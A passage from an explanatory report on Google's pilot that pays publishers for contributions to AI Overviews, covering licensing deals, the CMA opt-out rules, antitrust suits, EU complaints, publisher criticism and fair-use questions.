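| Perplexity's Comet Plus, 2025 | 80% of subscription revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million | Visits to articles, citations in AI answers, and tasks that AI agents carry out using the articles |
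| Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, 2026 | Depends on use | Grounding AI answers in articles, on terms the publisher sets |

The Wall Street Journal reported the sums for the first two deals, citing people familiar with them. The companies did not publish the amounts.

The New York Times had about $500 million in advertising revenue in 2024, so Amazon's payment equals 4% to 5% of that. This is at least 40 times the share that The Information reported for several small and midsize sites in Google's pilot, which was under 0.1%. But Amazon's payment also includes the right to train its models, and covers recipes and sports coverage as well as news. A large newspaper can also demand more than a blog, partly because it can afford to sue.

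It is not possible to infer a price per use from a lump sum alone. Suppose an AI company pays a publisher $1 million a year for training and display, and its answers draw on the publisher's articles 10 million times that year. The company appears to pay ten cents per use. But if it would have paid $700,000 for the training rights alone, the display rights cost it only $300,000, or three cents per use. If use then rises to 50 million a year under the same contract, the combined price falls to two cents per use.

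A publisher paid a fixed fee gets its money even if nobody asks about the subjects it covers, whereas one in Google's pilot earns nothing in a month without such questions but could in principle earn more as use grows. A licence may also protect the AI company from a copyright claim, which is worth money to the company regardless of how often it uses the articles.

Perplexity's and Microsoft's schemes are closer to the pilot because payments depend on use. A citation can earn money from Perplexity, while a page that supplies only a link earns nothing in Google's pilot. Perplexity's Comet Plus subscription launched at $5 a month, of which $4 goes to the publishers' share. Publishers therefore know where the money comes from, though each still needs usage data to check its own part. Google has not disclosed what funds its pilot.

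### Withdrawing from AI answers in Search

On 3 June 2026, Google announced a Search Console setting that lets a site withdraw from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in Discover. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (2026), testing began with some site owners in the United Kingdom, and a worldwide release would follow. Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, also describes a release to only some owners.

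A site that opts out loses its links in these features and any visits from them. Google stops using its pages as input for the answers, usually within a day or two, though some pages take longer. The site therefore cannot earn from the pilot through AI Overviews or AI Mode while it is opted out. Its links can still appear among ordinary results, and Google says it does not use the choice as a ranking signal there.

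One site that withdrew estimated the loss at 21% of its visits from Google. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monthly visits from Google would lose 21,000, and its visits from ordinary results would have to rise by 27%, from 79,000 to 100,000, to make up the difference. If it recovered none of the lost visits, it would lose $630 a month at three cents a visit, the advertising value used in the earlier gardening example.

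The setting also does not cover the Gemini app or the training of AI models. For those, site owners have an older setting called Google-Extended, which governs both training and grounding outside Search, so a publisher cannot use it to refuse training while still letting the Gemini app ground answers in its pages. This matters in the pilot because contributions to Gemini answers can earn money.

### What the British rules require

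Google announced the setting on the same day that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered it to offer one. In October 2025, the CMA had designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, meaning it has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The designation allows the CMA to impose rules on Google's conduct, but it is not a finding that Google broke the law.

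The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI, explain how it uses that content, and attribute it clearly in AI answers. Google must also give publishers data on how users engage with their content in Search's AI features. It may not rank a site lower or display it differently in ordinary results because the publisher opted out.

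Google must let publishers withdraw single pages or directories, which are sections of a site, as well as whole sites. A gardening site could then keep its plant catalogue in AI Overviews and withdraw the guides that cost the most to write. Google objected that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to itself and publishers, and that users would get inconsistent results. The CMA found no evidence that page-level controls would need more crawling, and noted that Google already offers similar choices in other settings. Google later accepted that such controls were feasible, but said it needed nine months to introduce them. The full requirement also has a nine-month deadline, in early March 2027.

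Publishers also persuaded the CMA to cover fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a particular task. They argued that Google could otherwise fine-tune its models on pages it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. The protection applies only to future training, and Google does not have to remove material its models have already been trained on. Google may still use copies of articles in open-source datasets.

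The CMA rejected a request for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some publishers had said they might feel obliged to stay in Overviews because Overviews are so prominent, and feared that Google would bundle the two. The CMA judged that more settings could make the choice too complicated. A publisher that objects only to AI Mode may therefore have to opt out of both.

The British rules neither require Google to pay for content nor set a method for calculating a fair price. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up work on fair terms, and some respondents doubted that publishers could afford to opt out. The CMA replied that the controls would help publishers bargain and that it would monitor whether publishers secured fair payment. In its press release, it left open further measures "to ensure a fair exchange of value". The payments reported in September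 are relevant to that monitoring, but a pilot of about 100 invited sites is weak evidence of what British publishers could negotiate once the controls are fully in place.

### When a threat to withdraw has value

A publisher's bargaining power depends on how much Google would lose if that publisher left, which is what leave-one-out measures. If ten sites publish interchangeable guides to moss, no single site has any leverage, because Google can write the same answer from the other nine, so the ten would have to act together.

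A site with the only guide to an obscure game can make a credible threat on its own, but it takes a risk because Google may be willing to show a worse answer or none.

Google's European news experiment tested the withdrawal of a much larger group of publishers. During negotiations over payments under the EU's copyright directive, Google removed their content from ordinary search results for 1% of users in eight EU countries. It reported in March 2025 that use fell slightly, but that revenue did not change, either from Search advertising or across all Google's properties, including its network for placing ads on other websites. Google concluded that the lost searches had generated little or no revenue.

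The result is a reason to doubt that news publishers could get much from Google by threatening to leave ordinary search. Google had an interest in a low figure because it was negotiating what to pay, but the security firm Coalfire later confirmed the test's set-up, execution and calculations. That review supports Google's numbers more than its conclusion, because users who lose news during a test may behave differently from users who lose it permanently and have time to find another search engine.

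Sites outside news may have more leverage, because news searches attract few advertisements while a search for the best lawn mower attracts many. But Google may need current reporting for AI answers in a way that it does not for a list of links. Its decision to pay news agencies for real-time information in Gemini suggests that it sees some value in such reporting, even if little of that value would appear in Search advertising revenue.

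### Penske Media's lawsuit

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Billboard and Variety, sued Google in a federal court in Washington in September 2025. It argued that Google used its dominance in search to make publishers supply content for AI Overviews and for training, since those that refused risked losing their place in Search. It also alleged that Overviews reduced visits to its sites and the advertising and subscription revenue from those visits. The education company Chegg had filed a similar suit earlier that year.

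Penske's main claims included "reciprocal dealing", in which a company makes its customers provide something in return for using its services, and tying, in which it makes them accept one product to get another. Penske said that in a competitive market Google would have to pay to republish Penske's work or train AI on it.

Google answered that it had no agreement with Penske to exchange content for traffic (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). It described AI Overviews as an improvement to Search, not a separate product, and said that publishers could always opt out of indexing. Opting out of indexing removes a publisher from Google's results altogether. Jason Kint, the chief executive of Digital Content Next, attended a hearing and had the impression that Judge Amit Mehta was not receptive to Google's account, according to Search Engine Journal.

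Mehta nevertheless dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026, the day after The Information published the pilot's payment amounts. He wrote that the companies had shown only that they expected traffic in return for content, and that "an expectation is not an agreement". The tying claim failed because they had not shown that AI Overviews were a separate product, and the attempted monopolisation claim failed because they had defined the market too vaguely (久遠, 2026, *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*). The court did not consider the state-law claims.

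At this stage, a judge asks whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true. Mehta therefore did not need to weigh traffic records or experiments, and his ruling does not establish that AI Overviews leave publishers' traffic unharmed. He expressed some sympathy for publishers whose work Google repurposes without payment, but held that antitrust law could not substitute for legislation.

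*Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) relays The Information's view that the dismissal of Penske's and Chegg's antitrust suits leaves publishers with few options beyond licensing deals with Google. The ruling is a serious setback for US antitrust claims, because Mehta had already dismissed a similar case by two newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, in March. But Penske and Chegg can appeal, and the ruling does not decide whether Google's use of articles infringes copyright, as Abu-Fadel notes in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (2026).

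Abu-Fadel also mentions a recent copyright victory for Thomson Reuters, which an appeals court upheld. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had used material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database to train a competing legal AI product. A publisher suing over AI Overviews would have a different case, because Google retrieves pages to write an answer and often links to them.

### The European Commission's inquiry

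On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google had broken EU competition rules by using publishers' content for AI. One concern is that Google used the content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately or letting them refuse, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). The Commission is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos, and whether privileged access to content gives Google an unfair advantage over rival AI developers.

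Google's new opt-out setting could answer the complaint about refusal. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use it and what would influence their decision. Their replies, due by 28 August, could affect the outcome, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, explains that many might not use it because they would lose visibility in the part of the page that people increasingly see first, even though staying in lets Google answer their readers' questions.

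In August 2026, a French publishers' trade association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, which had launched in France on 22 July. It wanted the authority to follow a July decision requiring Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume talks with the media, according to Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). France has already fined Google in disputes over "neighbouring rights", the branch of copyright that covers the reuse of news snippets. Unlike the British requirement, the remedy the association seeks would oblige Google to develop a payment scheme.

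On 29 October, five French organisations representing magazines, specialist and independent news sites, other online publishers and digital marketing businesses announced a complaint to the Commission. They said they would submit documents gathered since the French launch. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, and they have not published the complaint (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

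The Commission's investigation was still open at that point. It could end with binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. A fine would go to the EU budget, not to publishers, but a finding that Google broke the rules would help a publisher suing for damages in a national court.

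## What publishers and critics said, and Google's reply

Most of the publishers' comments on the pilot come from anonymous executives who spoke to Digiday and The Information in September 2026. Some were taking part in the pilot, but the published accounts don't make clear whether others were.

| Remark | Speaker | In the pilot? | First reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google should be more transparent, but the precedent is hopeful | A publisher executive | Yes | Davies and Guaglione |
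| Google uses the content and decides for itself what it is worth | An executive at a publisher | Yes | The Information |
| "Quite black box" | An executive "with knowledge of the matter" | Not stated | Davies and Guaglione |
| "Peanuts" next to advertising revenue | A publisher executive | Not stated | Davies and Guaglione |
| "Lowball numbers" that do not make joining worthwhile | A publisher executive | Not stated | Davies and Guaglione |

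### What participants want from the pilot

The first executive in the table "definitely" wished that Google were more transparent, according to Slashdot, but was also hopeful that it was setting a precedent for paying publishers directly. On this view, a small payment is worth accepting because it establishes that Google pays for such use, and publishers can argue about the amount later.

The executive who spoke to The Information objected to the way Google sets the price, which higher payments would not change. In the passage that Schwartz quoted, the executive thought Google was testing an arrangement in which publishers supply the material and Google alone decides what it is worth. In an ordinary licence the two sides agree on a price before the buyer uses the work, but in the pilot Google values a page after using it. The published rules let publishers cancel but mention no way to dispute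 a valuation.

Barry Schwartz, who covers search marketing and is not in the pilot, said in the 30 September video that Google had shared no formula linking payments to impressions, clicks or the amount of content used, and that it "needs to be a little more transparent of how they're paying", according to Rijo.

Davies and Guaglione reported Google's reply that this is an early-stage learning pilot to test how best to reward high-quality content. That would explain why the earnings panel is so basic, and perhaps why payments fluctuate, since a company testing prices has to vary them. The explanation is less convincing the longer the pilot runs, and Google's support pages had mentioned it since at least April.

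Google also has a reasonable case for secrecy that its reported reply leaves out. Publishers that knew the formula could write pages to trigger payments, much as some sites already write pages to suit Google's ranking systems. But Google could tell each site how many contributions it had made in a month without disclosing how it values them. An owner whose earnings fell from $400 to $200 would then know whether Google had used the site half as often or paid half as much each time. Owners can't learn this from the click figures that Google added to Search Console in December, because a link can attract clicks without earning anything in the pilot.

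Some publishers see the pilot mainly as a chance to learn what content is useful to Google's AI and adapt their own to match, The Information reported. They can't learn much, because they see only a monthly total of their earnings. Suppose a site publishes 50 repair guides in May and its earnings rise from $200 to $260 in June. The increase could have come from the guides, a seasonal rise in questions about repairs, or a change in Google's rates. A company with several enrolled sites could learn more by changing one and comparing it with the others, if Google reports each site's earnings separately.

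Acting on the information could also cost a publisher money. Readers may no longer need to open the pages that supply most of an AI answer. In the AOP's British figures, how-to guides lost search visits while opinion pieces did not. A site that moved its writers from columns to guides might earn another $1,000 from the pilot but lose more than that in advertising.

The published accounts contain no comment from the pilot's top earner, although people familiar with the programme told The Information that the payments were a larger share of that publisher's revenue. It would have good reason to want a stable formula. If payments halved, a site that got 10% of its income from the pilot would lose 5% of its income, while a site that got 0.1% would lose only 0.05%.

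### Complaints about the amounts

The best-known criticisms of the pilot are that it pays "peanuts" and that Google offered "lowball numbers." The first compares the payments with what a site earns from advertising, while the second implies that Google could pay more and has deliberately started low. According to Digital Matters, the executive who said "lowball numbers" was explaining why the money was not enough to justify opting in, so this person may have turned the offer down.

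Google told Davies and Guaglione that the payments come on top of the traffic and tools it already provides. By that reasoning, a publisher should judge the payments together with its visits from Search. This is a fair answer for a site that still gets most of its old traffic, but a site that has lost half its search visits receives the payment on top of a much smaller benefit, and Google's reply does not address that loss.

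The claim to reward "high-quality content" also does not always hold, because even a carefully researched page earns nothing in a month when Google's model relies on other sites.

Digital Matters, a marketing blog, defended the pilot, arguing that access to payments matters more than their size. It had earlier found that publishers with AI licences get better treatment in AI answers, and that five groups take 69% of the benefit. Getting such a licence requires a lawyer and an audience large enough to interest an AI company. If Google opened the pilot to everyone, an association that publishes forty articles a year could join through Search Console.

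Participants have to accept Google's Program Terms, so the blog goes too far when it suggests that there is no contract to review. For now, Google also chooses whom to invite. Enrolment is easy because small sites don't need a lawyer to negotiate, but the drawback is that Google doesn't let them negotiate at all, which is much the same thing the participating executive complained about.

### Why several larger publishers stayed out

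Several larger publishers declined to join, hoping to push Google towards a better offer, according to Rijo's account of a report in The Information. Refusing can make sense even if it will probably fail, because a publisher gives up little by waiting.

Suppose a large publisher would earn $50,000 a year in the pilot and thinks that holding out for a year might bring a contract worth $1 million more. On average, it gains by waiting if its chance of getting that contract is above 5% (50,000 ÷ 1,000,000). A small site that would earn $300 a year in the pilot, and could gain at most an extra $3,000 by holding out, needs a chance above 10%. Its real chance is probably close to zero, since Google has little reason to negotiate with it individually. This difference may partly explain why the pilot has appealed more to small and midsize companies.

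The calculation assumes that joining would spoil the chance of a better contract. It may not, because participants can cancel at any time. A large publisher might still worry that Google would later cite its acceptance as proof of what the content is worth. It might also worry about what rights the Program Terms give Google. The published extracts from the help page do not settle this.

Holding out has a more basic weakness. Suppliers normally gain leverage by refusing to deliver, but a publisher that declines the pilot turns down the payment without withholding its content from Google.

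| Publisher's choice | Can Google use its pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode? | Can those answers earn it money in the pilot? | Can links in them bring it visits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Declines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Declines and opts out of AI answers in Search | No | No | No |

When a publisher moves from the first row to the second, Google saves the payment and loses nothing. The publisher can put pressure on Google only by moving to the third row, where it also gives up its links in the AI answers. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* calls the decision difficult for publishers and reports that AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Even if a publisher moves to the third row, Google can often write a similar answer from other sites.

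Chris Dicker, chief executive of the publisher Candr Media Group, feared in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that Google might eventually extend the single setting for AI Overviews and AI Mode to all of Discover. Many publishers now rely on Discover for traffic, but Dicker offered no evidence that Google plans such a change. Erickson says the controls give website owners more choice and repeats Google's promise about ordinary rankings, but that promise does not replace the visits a site loses from AI answers.

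Large publishers would have more leverage if they withdrew together. The Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* concludes that a news publisher negotiating alone will always be at a disadvantage against much richer AI companies. Coordination is difficult, however, because each publisher would gain if its rivals withdrew from the AI answers while it stayed in. American competition law also restricts agreements among competitors to fix a price or boycott a buyer.

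A publisher may also have few other buyers. One person interviewed by the Reuters Institute thought OpenAI was signing about one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. A country's second-largest newspaper could therefore refuse Google's offer and then fail to get a deal with OpenAI.

Jason Kint of the trade body Digital Content Next described to Press Gazette the pressure on publishers to accept AI deals tied to Google News Showcase, which are separate from the pilot. Kint said a publisher that has built its Showcase fee into its annual budget may have to lay off journalists if it refuses the new terms, while suing Google could mean hundreds of millions in legal costs. The risk of layoffs applies less to the pilot, which does not replace an existing fee, but the legal costs are a concern for any publisher that hopes to pressure Google by threatening to sue.

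Kint also argued that deals with a handful of publishers would let Google keep "abusing its market power" and damaging the open web. Google's general answer to such criticism is that it supports the web by sending billions of clicks to sites every day, and Erickson describes the new partnerships as an addition to that. Kint's complaint is about the incentives for all publishers, which a scheme for about 100 sites can't do much to change, even if it treats its participants well.

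### The "legal fig leaf" argument

Davies and Guaglione opened their article with critics' charge that the pilot looks less like a meaningful payout than a "legal fig leaf". Publishers and regulators accuse Google of using content in AI answers without paying for it. The critics' reasoning is presumably that, by paying some publishers a little, Google can tell a court or regulator that it does pay. Since participating publishers join voluntarily and can leave whenever they like, Google can also say that they find the terms acceptable. A regulator might then decide not to impose a payment scheme that would cost Google far more.

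The timing fits this account. If tests began less than a year before The Information's report, they started after Penske Media sued Google in September 2025. Google has also used the pilot in its political arguments. Erickson's June post mentions it and warns against "top-down, fragmented regulations". Google's policy paper on AI governance in the United States cites the pilot as an example of new partnerships (Brooker, *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, 2026).

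A voluntary scheme also lets Google pay publishers without admitting that it has to. In testimony to British lawmakers, covered by Digiday's *The Rundown*, Google would not accept that it owes publishers payment for AI Overviews, yet the pilot now pays for contributions to them. Google's use of the word "reward" fits that position because the word doesn't imply that payment is owed.

Other facts fit less well with the idea that the pilot exists mainly for show. Google did not announce the tests or mention payments in either of its June descriptions. One publisher is earning more than $1 million a year, which is more than Google would need to pay for appearances. The pilot also extends far beyond news, although news publishers have been among Google's most organised opponents. Google also has a commercial reason to experiment, because its answers depend on other people's pages, and websites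 that lose their income may stop updating them. It could want both better answers and some legal protection, so evidence for one motive does not rule out the other.

The pilot has probably not protected Google much so far. Judge Mehta's reported reasons for dismissing the Penske and Chegg suits do not include payments to publishers. A small payment to invited sites does little to address the European Commission's concern about appropriate payment, and nothing to address its concern about the right to refuse.

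Britain's CMA is monitoring whether publishers secure fair payment. Google could cite the pilot as evidence that voluntary arrangements are developing. Publishers could reply that when Google alone sets the price, several sites receive payments worth less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue, so the CMA should step in.

The Information expected publishers to keep complaining despite the programme. On 29 October, five French organisations announced a complaint to the Commission, which supports that prediction to some extent. But AI Overviews had been available in France for only three months by then, and the groups were not necessarily reacting to the pilot.

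Brookings, an American research institute, criticises the wider market for AI licences. It argues that AI companies use journalism to improve their products but often return none of the value to the source, repeating what happened with search engines and social media, only faster. It also says that publishers cannot opt out without harming their visibility in search. Google's new setting reduces that harm in ordinary results, but a site that uses it still disappears from the AI answers. The pilot returns some money to publishers, but Google still controls both the audience and the price.

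### Could the payments help publishers in court?

The pilot could also hurt Google in a copyright case. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the work, which can include the market for licences. Any unpaid use deprives the owner of a possible fee, so counting every such fee would be circular. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court therefore considered only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. A clearing house already sold licences to photocopy journal articles, and the publishers won.

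A publisher suing over AI Overviews could use the pilot as evidence of such a market. Google has shown that it can identify pages that contribute to answers, assign a sum of money to them and pay about 100 sites through a dashboard that many owners already use. That would make it harder for Google to argue that paying for grounding is impractical. The participant who hoped for a precedent may have been thinking of commercial negotiations rather than lawsuits.

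Google could respond that an early-stage test is not yet a market. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* gives this some support, saying that markets of this kind are "not very far along at all". Nikhil Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, described their pricing as still extremely complex. Another executive said a fair price depends on whether an AI agent uses the information once, keeps it for a period, indexes it permanently or trains a model on it. But a publisher relying on the *Texaco* test would only have to show that the market is likely to develop, not that it is already mature.

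Judges have disagreed about whether lost licence fees count as harm in AI cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a federal judge refused to count the fees that authors might have charged for training, because of the circularity problem. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the trial judge did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. Both cases were about training, and grounding may be harder to defend. In a May 2025 report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office considered retrieval-augmented generation less likely to be "transformative" when it produces summaries of retrieved works such as news articles. A transformative use gives a work a new purpose or character, which favours fair use.

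Even if the pilot helped publishers prove that a market exists, its low payments could reduce their damages. Courts can base damages on a reasonable licence fee, and Google could point to what participants accepted. A publisher that took $500 for a year of contributions would struggle to claim that the same use was worth $5 million. The publisher could answer that Google alone set the price, so the $500 does not show what a willing buyer and seller would have agreed. If the publisher had registered its articles with the Copyright Office in time, it could instead ask for statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, without proving what a licence would have cost.
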